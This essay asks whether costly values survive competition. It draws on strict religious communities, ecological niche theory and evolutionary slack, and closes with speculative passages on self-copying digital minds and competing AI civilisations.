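For many generations, some religious communities have given up income, schooling or technology for the sake of a way of life. They serve as natural experiments in whether values can survive competition, and their members are easy to count. It may take a long time to learn whether conscious experience can survive. The Amish of North America travel by horse and buggy and finish school at about 14, yet their population has grown by almost a third since 2017. The Shakers gave up marriage and have nearly died out.

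### Why strict rules can pay

In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed an explanation for why churches that demand a lot from their members often do better than churches that demand little. Much of what a congregation provides, such as worship, teaching and help in hard times, depends on how much its members contribute. This attracts free riders, who benefit but contribute little. A congregation can't easily measure sincerity, but it can require unusual clothes or forbid certain foods. Such rules make life outside the group less rewarding, so they are hardest on people who spend most of their time outside it.

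Suppose that everyone has 40 free hours a week, and that an hour outside the group is worth one unit. Devoted members give the group 30 hours and casual members give it 10. An hour in the group is worth more when other members give more time. It is worth one unit if the average is 20 hours and 1.5 units if the average is 30, and its value rises linearly in between.

If all members are devoted, each gets 30 × 1.5 + 10 = 55 units. A casual person who joins gets 10 × 1.5 + 30 = 45, more than the 40 units available outside, so casual people keep joining until the average falls to 20 hours. By then everybody gets 40 units, the same as they would get without the group.

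Now the group adopts a dress code that puts off employers and friends, so an hour spent outside the group is worth only 0.6 units to a member. A casual person would get only 33 units by joining, so they stay away. Devoted members lose something too, but they benefit from each other's full effort and end up with 51 units.

| Type of group | Devoted member gets | Casual member gets |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, half the members casual | 40 | 40 |
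| Strict dress code, all members devoted | 51 | 33, so none join |
| No rules, but the group can see who is devoted | 55 | The group turns them away |

A casual person could also respond to the dress code by giving 30 hours, and would then get 51 units. Strict rules can therefore work by changing how members spend their time as well as by keeping people out.

The last row of the table matters most in the long run. The dress code uses four units per member and is worth having only because devotion is hard to see. Like a hot temper, it would lose out if people could inspect for devotion easily and reliably.

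Iannaccone's theory accounts well for strict sects but less well for groups that require a moderate sacrifice, as Makowsky (2010) points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*. Many large, old churches are of this kind. They recruit mainly from their members' children, and their strict rules may serve a different purpose, which is to keep children from acquiring the tastes, friends and skills that would make it easy to leave.

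### Communes in nineteenth-century America

Communes are a good test of the theory because members who share the proceeds of their work are always tempted to let others do the work. For *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the demands each commune made on its members, including required rituals and taboos such as bans on meat or alcohol. They used the number of years a commune lasted to measure how well its members cooperated.

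Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. In secular communes, the number of demands made no difference.

Iannaccone's model doesn't predict that contrast, since a secular dress code should deter free riders as well as a religious one. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer one explanation. Members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life on earth it promised, whereas religious communes promise a reward after death, which hardship in this life doesn't refute. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich links costly displays, such as firewalking and animal sacrifice, to deep commitment to a group's beliefs. A sacrifice may persuade onlookers, including children, that the person making it really believes. It would have less of this effect where members regard the rule requiring it as a practical measure that they could vote to drop.

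The causation could also run the other way. A commune that lasts for 60 years has more time to add rules than one that collapses after two, and it leaves more documents recording them. Strict communes may also attract people already unusually willing to cooperate. Nobody assigned communes their rules at random, so the study can't separate the effects of the rules from differences in who chose to join.

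Later work weakens the case further. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, review older studies in which religious communes nearly always outlived secular ones. In the largest, which covered 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious communes and 17% of the secular ones lasted ten years. But most of these studies did not control for other differences between religious and secular communes. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for such differences. Size, age and land ownership were significantly related to survival.

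The method may explain part of this result. If religion helps communes last and grow, comparing only communes of the same age and size removes much of religion's effect. Five years is also a short time in the life of a commune. And Bader and colleagues' directory left out traditional monasteries and most Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest and most durable communities in America. The evidence that strict rules help religious groups last is therefore suggestive, and there is little sign that the same rules would sustain a good without religion.

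### Children, converts and people who leave

A commune can last for a long time without its way of life spreading. For a community that takes in few outsiders, growth depends on births and on how many children stay:

growth per generation = (children per couple ÷ 2) × share of children who stay

The formula ignores early deaths and assumes that everyone who stays has a family.

| Children per couple | Growth per generation if 85% stay | Share who must stay to keep numbers steady |
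|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 31% |

The second row roughly describes the Amish. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders ever join. The Amish population grew from 318,390 in 2017 to about 421,200 in June 2026, or 3.2% a year, a rate that would double it in 22 years. Growth slowed to about 2.5% in the latest year, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years.

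The Hutterites, like the Amish, are Anabaptist Christians. They use modern farm machinery but own almost everything in common. When a colony reaches about 150 people, it buys land and splits in two. The apparent sacrifice of private property helps the colonies multiply, because what members don't consume can pay for the next colony and people who leave take no share of the land. A few hundred Hutterites founded the first American colonies in the 1870s. By 1950 there were about 8,500, and women who had finished having children had about ten each. Families have since become much smaller and growth has slowed, but the population is now roughly 50,000.

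The Shakers had common property, strict discipline and distinctive worship, and several thousand people belonged to their communities in the mid-nineteenth century. They were also celibate. If members of a celibate group stay for 40 years on average, the group has to recruit a fortieth of its membership every year to keep its size. The Shakers relied on converts and on orphans they had taken in, but many of the orphans left when they grew up. By the mid-2020s only two or three Shakers remained, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

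The Shakers outlasted nearly every other commune in American history. Solidarity kept their communities going for more than two centuries, but it could not make up for the lack of births under their rule of celibacy. Catholic monasteries have lasted far longer with the same rule because they belong to a large church whose other members have children and send some of them to the monasteries.

### Israel's Haredi Jews

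The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger test. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time into adulthood while their wives earn the family's income. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives the figures.

| | Haredim | Other Israeli Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Men aged 25 to 66 in work | 54% | 87% |
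| Net monthly income per person, in shekels | 4,027 | 8,307 |
| Families in poverty | 33% | 14% |

There were 1.45 million Haredim in 2025, about 14% of all Israelis. Their population is growing by about 4.2% a year, which Cahaner and Malach describe as the fastest growth of any population in the developed world. A community growing this fast can increase its share of total income even if its members are poor. Between 2009 and 2025 the Haredi population grew by 94%, while the rest of the non-Arab population grew by 26%. If the ratio between the two groups' average incomes had stayed the same, the combined income of the Haredim would have risen by about half relative to that of the others. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Haredi men's pay has fallen sharply compared with other men's.

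The figures also fit Iannaccone's idea that members of strict groups get a lot from one another. Forty per cent of Haredim volunteer, compared with 23% of other Jews, and the community runs interest-free loan funds. Among Haredim, fewer families struggle to afford food (25%) than are officially poor (33%), while the reverse is true among other Israeli Jews. Thrift and discount shops explain some of this, but mutual help probably does as well.

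State support makes the Haredim harder to interpret than the Amish. In 2002 only about a third of Haredi men worked. By 2015 economic need and government policy had raised the share to 52%, and then the rise stopped. Between 2013 and 2023 the number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83%, much faster than the population, and Cahaner and Malach think more generous state support was the likely reason. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. People who donate to religious seminaries also get tax relief, which the state's own representative called indirect state support in a 2026 court case described in The Jerusalem Post's *High Court weighs future of yeshiva tax-benefits petition*.

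These changes suggest that full-time study has different prospects from the rest of Haredi family and community life. Large families and close communities don't seem to depend on most men studying, since the population kept growing by about 4% a year while more men took jobs. Full-time study rises and falls with its funding, as one would expect of a costly good that others help pay for.

Military service is the most bitter part of the dispute. Only 2,560 Haredi men enlisted in 2024, and many of them no longer consider themselves Haredi. That year the Supreme Court struck down the exemption for Haredi men, which had lasted eight decades. Jaffa (2026) reports in *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ‘unconstitutional’ freeze on arrests* that parliament voted in July 2026 to stop arresting Haredi draft evaders for seven months. The court struck down that law too, and eight of the nine judges held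 that it violated equality before the law. The Yeshiva World's *CLOCK IS TICKING* reports that in November the court gave the interior minister 30 days to decide whether discounts on municipal property tax should depend on a man's draft status.

The Haredim have opponents, but the vote share of their two main parties rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties before new government announcement* (2026) describes how Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, sought the support of one of these parties after the October 2026 election as he tried to replace Benjamin Netanyahu as prime minister. On 4 December, i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s conscription deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions* (2026) reported a proposed agreement that would exempt all religious students from conscription and was awaiting their rabbis' approval. Several members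 of Eisenkot's own party called it a capitulation. His negotiators answered that a change of government required concessions.

A growing religious community can therefore use its political influence to secure public funding for its way of life, but its growth also raises the cost to everyone else. Today there are six other Israelis for every Haredi. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports a forecast that this number will fall to a little more than three. If public support per Haredi stayed the same, the cost to each other Israeli would nearly double. Under the same forecast, Haredim would make up 40% of those eligible for military service by 2050, up from 23.5%, and Israel's national income could be 10% lower if they do not integrate.

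### Living inside a larger society

The Amish receive much less public money, but they too depend on the country around them. Wisconsin fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade, when state law required attendance until 16. The fathers argued that high school would draw their children away from the faith. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to practise a religion outweighed the state's interest in one or two more years of school. The court was impressed that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries without high school.

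The exemption probably helps the Amish keep their children. Teenagers who spend those years working beside their parents may come to love the life, and they also reach adulthood with few qualifications for any other. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the court had hardly asked what the children themselves wanted. People who stay because they value the community and people who stay because leaving is too hard count equally in a fitness calculation, but anyone who hopes to preserve the good itself has to distinguish between them.

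Congress has also exempted the Amish from Social Security taxes, but on stricter terms. Members must give up the benefits too, and their church must look after those who can't support themselves. An arrangement like this can continue no matter how many Amish there are, whereas a subsidy for full-time study becomes harder to afford as the number of students rises.

The Amish also benefit from protections that are easy to overlook because everybody in the country has them. They refuse to fight and rely on the American state for defence. They sell furniture and farm produce to outsiders, and they go to hospital. Medicine alone may account for most of their growth. In many societies before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood. If that were true of the Amish, with five children per couple and 85% of survivors staying in the community, their population would multiply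 by 1.06 each generation instead of 2.1 and take about three centuries to double.

The Hutterites show some of what can happen when a host country stops protecting a pacifist community. They left Russia in the 1870s after it ended their exemption from military service. In 1918, after two young Hutterites who had refused to serve died in American military custody, most of the colonies moved to Canada. They survived because another country was willing to take them. A pacifist community that no other country would accept would have to arm itself or submit to people who were armed.

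### Does the way of life pay for itself?

All four communities look uncompetitive by income, but three have grown faster than their neighbours, so most of what they gave up has brought an advantage that income doesn't show. Their practices are therefore mostly poor examples of goods that lose under competition. Celibacy is the clearest exception, and full-time study that depends on public money may be another.

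The strongest rival to the Amish would be a community that had six children per family, helped its neighbours and kept 85% of its young people, but also sent them to university and let them drive. Hardly any secular community comes close. Either large families are very hard to sustain without strict religion, or nobody has yet found out how to do it. Some groups related to the Amish, such as the Beachy Amish, do drive cars. If they have as many children as the horse-and-buggy Amish and keep as large a share of them, then the horse and buggy is a fitness cost. If they lose more of their children to the outside world, the buggy may help retain enough members to make up for its disadvantages.

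The Amish also have an advantage in births only because other people choose to have few children. If everyone else had five children too, and kept more than 85% of them, the Amish would fall behind. A rival that could copy itself at will, and made one copy each year, with each copy doing the same, would grow about four million-fold in the 22 years the Amish take to double. Its copies could share its commitments from the start, so it would not need short schooling or a separate language to keep them from leaving.

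A devout community whose faith commanded it to multiply could also copy itself, and for a time it might keep pace with rivals that do the same. But every hour it spent on prayer or study would put it at a disadvantage against a sect that obeyed only that command.

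## Niches and the advantage of being rare

A community that spends hours in prayer loses to a sect that prays less if both use the same resources in the same way. But if they live differently, the community may survive in the one place that suits it, even if the sect grows faster almost everywhere else. A *niche* is a set of conditions and resources in which a type can grow even though others beat it elsewhere. Nature contains millions of species and no single best competitor has replaced them, so niches evidently protect many types. Can they also protect costly goods?

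### Two species in one tube

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested whether two species can live indefinitely on one source of food. He used two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. *The Struggle for Existence* describes how he put them in small tubes, and each day gave them a fixed ration of bacteria and took out a tenth of the *Paramecium* to count.

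Alone on this ration, *P. aurelia* grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* to 64. When they shared a tube, they had reached about 65 and 25 units by the fifth day and were eating the whole ration. From then on, each could grow only by taking food from the other. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it made up its daily losses and also took some of the food *P. caudatum* had been eating, until *P. caudatum* disappeared.

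The winner depended on small details. The bacteria in these tubes produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but still tolerated waste less well, so either could win.

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, states the general rule that "complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin imagines a bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their joint savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each depositor's money. The second depositor eventually holds everything, but if the two start with equal savings, it takes about 190,000 years for the first to be reduced to one cent.

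Experiments cannot refute this principle by itself. If two species coexist, a biologist who accepts the principle will assume they differ in some way and look for the difference. Hardin acknowledges this and compares the principle to Newton's first law, which scientists also test only as part of a larger theory.

Simha et al. (2022) describe the ecologist David Tilman's rule that the species able to persist on the least of a shared resource will outcompete the others. That species may not be the one that grows fastest when the resource is plentiful. Suppose minds that make music each need ten units of energy a day to keep their numbers steady, while minds without music need nine. The minds without music multiply until only nine units a day are left for each mind, and the musicians then dwindle.

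Gause got a different result with another pair of species, *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, neither of which eliminated the other. He reports in *The Principles of Biocoenology* that both could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* was better at eating bacteria in the upper layer and *P. bursaria* was better at eating yeast on the bottom.

### The paradox of the plankton

Open water seems to offer much less variety than Gause's tube. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how dozens of species of floating algae can live there together. They all compete for much the same nutrients, which run very short in summer, so one species should have outcompeted the rest.

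Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species wins. If one species needs about a season to exclude another, the next season may favour the species that was losing. He expected this among organisms whose generations last days or weeks. Fast-breeding bacteria may exclude their competitors before conditions change. Birds and mammals live through many seasons, so the winning species has to cope with all of them.

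But constant change should also make some species die out by chance, and mud from one lake showed that the same few algae had stayed common for very long periods. Hutchinson therefore also suggested other explanations. Some algae need vitamins that others release, predators may hold back the stronger species, and some lake algae may spend part of their lives on the bottom, where there are more niches.

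Like the bacteria, digital minds that copied themselves daily would have short generations. A high fitness cost can nearly eliminate a good within 100 generations, which for these minds would take about three months. Changing conditions could save the good only if they changed within that time and sometimes favoured its carriers.

Competitive exclusion is also less strict mathematically than Hardin's four-word statement of it. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) point out that earlier proofs of exclusion assumed a straight-line relationship between resources and growth. They construct a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources.

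### How different rivals must be

The ecologist Peter Chesson worked out how much weaker a species can be and still survive. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, uses two quantities. *Overlap* is 0 if two species share no resources and 1 if they use resources in exactly the same way. *Average fitness* is not a growth rate here. It is what a species can harvest when food is at its most plentiful, minus what it needs to maintain its numbers, divided by its sensitivity to shortages. Two species can coexist if

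overlap < (average fitness of the first ÷ average fitness of the second) < 1 ÷ overlap

At a niche overlap of 0.8, the fitness ratio must be between 0.8 and 1.25, so a species can persist if it is up to 20% less fit than its rival. At an overlap of 0.99, it can be only 1% less fit. The weaker species survives because members of the stronger one compete mainly with each other. When the stronger species becomes common, it runs short of its favourite food, and its population stops growing before it has taken everything the weaker one needs.

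The last column of the table assumes that both species are equally sensitive to shortages.

| Overlap | Lowest average fitness that can persist, if the rival's is 100 | Population share of a species whose average fitness is 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 99 | None |

A good that lowers fitness often does so by raising upkeep, and the added upkeep does more harm in poor surroundings. Suppose a group can harvest 100 units and needs 60 to maintain itself, which leaves 40. If it uses four units for music, its average fitness falls by 10%. In a harsher place where upkeep takes 90 units, only ten are left, and the same music lowers average fitness by 40%. The group could then survive beside a rival without music only if their niche overlap was below 0.6.

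### Hawks, doves and lizards

Rarity can be an advantage even among animals that eat the same food. In the *hawk–dove game*, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, two animals meet over food. A hawk fights until one side is hurt. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks, and two doves share the food. Suppose the food is worth four units and an injury takes away ten. Two hawks then lose three units each on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains four and the dove gains nothing. Two doves gain two each.

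| Share of hawks | Average gain of a hawk | Average gain of a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | −1.6 | 0.4 |

Hawks prosper when they are rare because they mostly meet doves, but as they become common they mostly meet and injure each other. The population settles at 40% hawks and 60% doves, even though a dove never beats a hawk. Biologists call it *negative frequency-dependent selection* when a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. The groups that held a disputed valley sacred settled at a quarter of the population for the same reason.

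Gentleness survives here without anyone protecting it, but only while fighting is dangerous. If fighters could restore themselves from a backup, an injury might cost three units instead of ten. Two hawks that fought would then each gain half a unit on average, and the doves would die out.

A new strategy can also displace the doves. Suppose an animal acts like a hawk when it found the food first and like a dove when the other animal did. Once such animals are common, they gain two units per meeting, while a dove gains one and a hawk gains half a unit.

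Male side-blotched lizards have three mating strategies. Genome Biology's *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (2000) explains that blue-throated males guard their mates, orange-throated males rely on aggression, and yellow-throated males sneak in on females that already have a partner. Zimmer (2026) recounts how the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively were puzzling over their data when Sinervo realized it was rock-paper-scissors. Orange males beat blue, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange.

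According to Pomona College, each type of male lizard can steal mates from another type when it is rare, and loses more of its own mates as it becomes common. Sinervo's group saw the proportions of the types rise and fall over six years, as the model predicted. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the genetic basis of the colours. The variation has lasted for 15 million years, according to Explorersweb's *New Study Explains Lizard Colors Through the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, but several populations have lost one or two of the types, usually including the yellow males.

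Honesty can also benefit from being rare. In Frank's model of business partners, honest people increase relative to cheats whenever they make up less than 75% of the population. But reciprocity is often harder to sustain when it is rare, because someone who returns help for help does well among others who do the same but badly as the only one in a population of cheats.

### Slow plants and flightless birds

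Some plants survive by living where faster-growing competitors can't. The ecologist Philip Grime called them *stress tolerators*. They live in deserts, deep shade, tundra or very poor soil. They grow slowly, keep their leaves for a long time and waste few nutrients. A fast-growing plant often replaces its thin leaves, which works well on rich soil but uses more nutrients than poor soil can supply. Bristlecone pines in California's White Mountains do well on dry, infertile ground where they have few competitors, and some are more than 4,000 years old.

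This shelter depends on the soil staying poor. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have been fertilising strips of an old meadow since 1856. The unfertilised strips still have around 40 plant species, while some of the heavily fertilised ones have only a few, because tall grasses shade out the rest. Similarly, a way of life that survives because nobody else can make a living in the same place could disappear when new technology makes that place worth taking.

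Birds on remote islands had a different kind of shelter, which lasted only as long as ground predators did not reach them. Flight requires large muscles that use a lot of energy, and without those predators many species lost the ability to fly. When people brought rats, cats and stoats, many flightless species died out. The kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, was down to about 50 birds in the mid-1990s and now depends on sanctuaries that people keep free of predators.

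The ancestors of these birds could fly, but selection on the islands had removed flight even before the rats came, because it no longer helped the birds enough to justify the energy it used. A place can therefore be very safe for a species and still not preserve a trait that someone values for its own sake.

### Would competing AIs be as varied as plankton?

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used plankton to argue against the fear that competition among AIs would leave a single ruthless type. Plankton live under harsh Malthusian conditions in a fairly uniform sea, but no "uber-plankton" has replaced the others. Millidge gives several reasons to expect the same of AIs. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns. Energy spent on one ability can't be spent on another, so no competitor can be best at everything. Each new type creates openings for others, as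 a population of traders creates work for auditors. When one type becomes very successful, the rest gain from specialising against it, which Millidge compares to weaker parties forming a coalition against whoever is about to take over.

Carlsmith adds that there may be no single ranking of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Among three competitors, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. If so, locusts would not necessarily beat everyone.

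Suppose locusts reach empty stars before a generous civilisation can. A heavily armed alliance defeats the locusts because they have spread too thinly to defend what they hold. The generous civilisation outgrows the alliance because it spends less on weapons. If each side also does better when it is rare, as with the lizards, all three could last indefinitely.

The generous civilisation has its place in this circle because it spends little on weapons, but a miserly civilisation could spend just as little, outgrow the alliance in the same way, and reinvest what the generous one gives away. The two would need the same resources and have the same enemies, so their overlap would be close to 1. At an overlap of 0.99, a gift that lowered average fitness by even 2% would let the miserly civilisation replace the generous one.

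The same problem arises in any niche. A type that has the good is protected from types that live differently, but hardly at all from a neighbour that lives the same way without the good. Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, so their variety doesn't show whether values would survive.

A niche protects a good if competitors can't survive in it without that good. Some Belgian abbeys sell beer under a "Trappist" label, which requires monks to supervise the brewing at their monastery. A commercial brewery can copy the recipe but can't use the label, so monastic life gives the abbey an advantage with customers who care about the label. The Achel brewery lost the label in 2021 because no monks lived at the abbey any more, although it went on brewing. This niche rewards having monks but could not supply new ones, and it exists only because customers value the label and trademark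 law protects it.

Few costly goods have a niche of this kind. Curiosity fits places where conditions keep changing, and loyalty fits dangerous work among partners who can't inspect each other. Caring for wild animals doesn't help anyone live in a particular place, unless visitors pay to see the animals. Even a suitable niche limits how common a good can become. Other Israelis have found the Haredi exemption from military service harder to accept as the number of exempt men has grown. A very small group may escape this pressure. Selection against the good may also be weak there, because chance matters more in small populations, but chance can also wipe the group out.

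### A competitor that can enter every niche

Gause's *P. aurelia* could not redesign itself to eat yeast from the bottom of the tube as well as *P. bursaria* did. Evolution can make such changes, but usually over many generations. In the Galápagos Islands, the descendants of one finch species came to eat seeds, insects, cactus and blood.

An AI that designs its successors might do the same deliberately, within days. It could build a fast model for financial markets, a frugal one for places with little energy and a patient one for deep space. These machines would be as varied as the finches but would all share the same values. A slow, contemplative community living on energy too sparse for anyone else would lose its protection from competition as soon as the frugal model arrived.

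A defender of niches can reply that redesign does not abolish trade-offs. General intelligence and the ability to redesign oneself use resources that a local specialist can save. If they take up 5% of a newcomer's resources, and the newcomer is otherwise no better than the specialist, the newcomer will lose in that niche. Size also slows a mind down. Millidge calculates that a mind spread over a shell around a star would have only about one thought every few minutes, because signals can't travel faster than light. Smaller, faster minds would have the advantage wherever speed mattered.

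The newcomer could avoid the first difficulty by sending specialists without unnecessary abilities, but it would then have to keep them loyal. Millidge describes "mind cancer", in which parts of a larger mind begin to reproduce for themselves, as cells do in a tumour. Distance makes this harder to prevent, because a probe in another galaxy has to make nearly all its decisions alone, and its aims may drift over millions of years. A mind that expected its probes to drift too far would have no reason to send them, which limits how far one set of values can spread.

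It is uncertain how strong this limit would be. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because generals and tax collectors served their own interests, and Millidge points out that an AI could send copies of itself instead of relying on such agents. He suspects that competing minds may eventually merge into a singleton, a world order with no outside rival. If copies stay loyal across large distances, one lineage could hold many niches for a very long time.

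Trade-offs favour specialists, whatever those specialists value. Millidge expects minds that belong to a larger mind to specialise far more than people can. A liver cell only has to do the liver's work because it belongs to a body, whereas a bacterium has to do everything for itself. A mind that only checked accounts, like one of Bostrom's outsourced modules, could keep its niche as long as there were accounts to check, and friendship, music or play would not help it do so.

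## Slack

*Slack* is the resources a mind has beyond what survival and competition demand, which it can spend for the time being without losing its place to a rival. Suppose a mind that checks accounts for a living needs 10 units of energy a day and earns 15. It can spend the other five on enjoying music. A neighbour that spent its own surplus on copying itself would grow faster, but as long as work is plentiful, the copies take nothing from the music lover.

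People living under slack can mistake it for a niche. In a niche, a type starts to grow again when it becomes rare, while under slack its share keeps falling, but too slowly to matter yet. If music lowers fitness by 1% per generation, the odds of music lovers against their rivals fall by about 4% in a century of human generations. Someone who studied only that century might conclude that music lovers had a niche.

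Wealth alone doesn't slow the losing type's decline, though it lets that type live well in the meantime. In Lewontin's example, the slower strain lost share even though broth was plentiful.

### The dream time

Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that people today have far more slack than their ancestors had, and perhaps more than their distant descendants will have. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, so serious mistakes were dangerous. Wealth now lets people live long, happy lives while acting on false beliefs or on values that lower their fitness. Hanson's clearest example is that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford.

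Hanson also suggests why people spend so much of their wealth on things that don't increase their fitness. Hunter-gatherers could keep little from a good year until a bad one except allies and a reputation. People may therefore have evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and moral causes when times are good. This spending was once useful because it won friends who would help in the next famine. In a rich country, good times last for generations, so people keep spending this way but never face a famine in which they would benefit from it.

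Hanson calls both the false beliefs and the costly values "delusions", but only the beliefs can be false. A couple who would rather have two children and a piano than six children are not mistaken. Hanson's forecast depends only on the fact that they will have fewer descendants.

### Burdens that later pay

Slack can also produce stronger competitors. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye has three parts that must evolve in order. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food, and none is useful without the other two. An animal with a complete eye would outcompete all the others. But if the least fit always died, the first animal with one part would die, and eyes would never evolve.

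Weaker selection gives animals with an unfinished eye more time to evolve a complete one. Suppose 1,000 animals have the first of its two parts, and their number falls by 1% per generation. About 100,000 of them will live before the line dies out. If one birth in a million adds the second part, there is about a 10% chance that it will appear in time. If the line shrank by 10% per generation, only about 10,000 would live, and the chance would be 1%. Some competition has to remain, though, or complete eyes would have no advantage and would not spread.

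Alexander finds the same pattern in business. After the Second World War, Japan's high tariffs on foreign cars gave Toyota time to develop a more efficient way of making cars. American tariffs were low enough that Toyota could then compete in the United States, and American firms eventually had to learn from it. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. These examples are selected successes, and Alexander points out that communist countries gave whole industries to state monopolies and did badly.

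All these inventions eventually helped their owners compete. Investors will even supply the slack for such projects, because they expect a share of the profits. An inventor with a good plan for fusion power can raise the money to spend ten years on it, but nobody can raise money on those terms to nurse a dying stranger. A good with an irreducible fitness cost never becomes a competitive advantage, however long slack protects it, so slack can only postpone its loss.

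### How small a cost escapes selection

Population genetics has a measure of how weak selection must be before chance takes over. In every generation, some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck, and in a small population luck can outweigh a small difference in fitness. As a rule of thumb, selection hardly acts on a cost smaller than

1 / (2 × Nₑ)

The *effective population size*, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population in which chance matters as much as in the real one. It is usually well below the number of individuals, because some leave no offspring and others leave many.

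The table's last column applies to a population in which each individual has one parent and half carry the good at the start. If the good had no fitness cost, its carriers would have a 50% chance of eventually taking over.

| Effective population size | Cost below which selection hardly acts | Chance that carriers take over if the good costs 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | Effectively none |

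The protection disappears quickly as the cost rises. At a cost of 0.5%, carriers in the population of 1,000 have less than a 1% chance of taking over. A cost of 1% falls below the threshold only if the effective population is smaller than 50. In a group of 50, chance alone eliminates one of two equally common types after about 70 generations on average, so the good's loss is no longer predictable, but its odds of survival are only roughly even.

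In a population of a trillion digital minds, selection could act against the good even if its cost were far too small to matter among people. But if a few hundred of those minds produced each new generation, and luck played a large part in which ones did, the effective population might be only a few hundred.

### The song of the Bengalese finch

Caged birds have slack of another kind, because their keepers feed them and keep predators away. Bengalese finches descend from white-rumped munias, wild songbirds of East Asia that bird-keepers brought to Japan about 250 years ago. Thomas and Kirby (2018), in *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, stress that breeders chose the birds for white plumage and not for song. *The domestication of the larynx* gives fecundity in captivity as the trait breeders wanted, but also reports that they did not select for song.

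The Bengalese finch's song changed anyway. *To Tame a Songbird* (Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues, 2025) reports that these finches vary the order of their notes more than munias do. A young finch that hears several tutors combines parts of their songs, while a young munia copies only one tutor. When researchers had each kind of bird raise the other's chicks, the finches learned munia songs better than the munias learned finch songs.

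The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes the change to relaxed selection. According to *Selection, domestication, and the emergence of learned*, he thinks domestication shielded song from selection, so random genetic changes could erode the munia's inborn preference for a particular kind of song. What a young bird happened to hear and remember then had more influence. Thomas and Kirby report evidence from wild munias that fits this explanation. The birds sing more complex songs where fewer related species live, perhaps because they have less need for a song that distinguishes them from other species. *Vocal learning* adds that the finches' songs are complex partly because the birds copy their tutors less faithfully and improvise.

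Other explanations give selection a larger role. The biologist Kazuo Okanoya has argued that females prefer complex songs, and that males were free to sing them once they no longer had to find food or avoid predators. Berkeley Science Review's *song and freedom in the evolution of human language* (2015) mentions a third possibility, that breeders may have favoured calm birds that tolerated cages, and that such birds may stay juvenile in other ways, including an ability to learn more varied songs.

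Farias-Virgens and colleagues looked for traces of selection in the genomes of 11 finches and 11 munias. Around several genes that affect stress and aggression, the traces were weaker or absent in the finches, as expected if life in a cage had relaxed selection. But the finches also had new traces of selection, some around genes that affect dopamine and the brain circuits for song, so relaxed selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The new traces do not show that selection favored song itself, because some of the same genes also affect appetite.

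### Drift away from what people value

If Deacon is right, the richer song appeared without anyone wanting it, and random changes might just as easily have produced a song that people found dull. Millidge objects that slack mostly leads to drift of this kind. There are many more ways to damage a well-adapted mind or custom than to improve it, so random changes tend to lower fitness and produce strange results that people don't value either. Millidge credits competition, not slack, with producing kindness and fairness.

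Hanson has become more worried about slack for a similar reason. In *dreamtime drift*, written 15 years after his original essay, he admits he overlooked how quickly cultures now change from within. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if its driver corrects the steering often enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that adopted harmful customs. Today a single elite culture influences most of the world, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures rarely die. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

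Hanson expects some customs to drift at random and others to drift back towards human nature, which farming societies had suppressed, so that people live more like foragers. He associates this return to forager ways with more leisure, travel and democracy, and with less war, religion and fertility.

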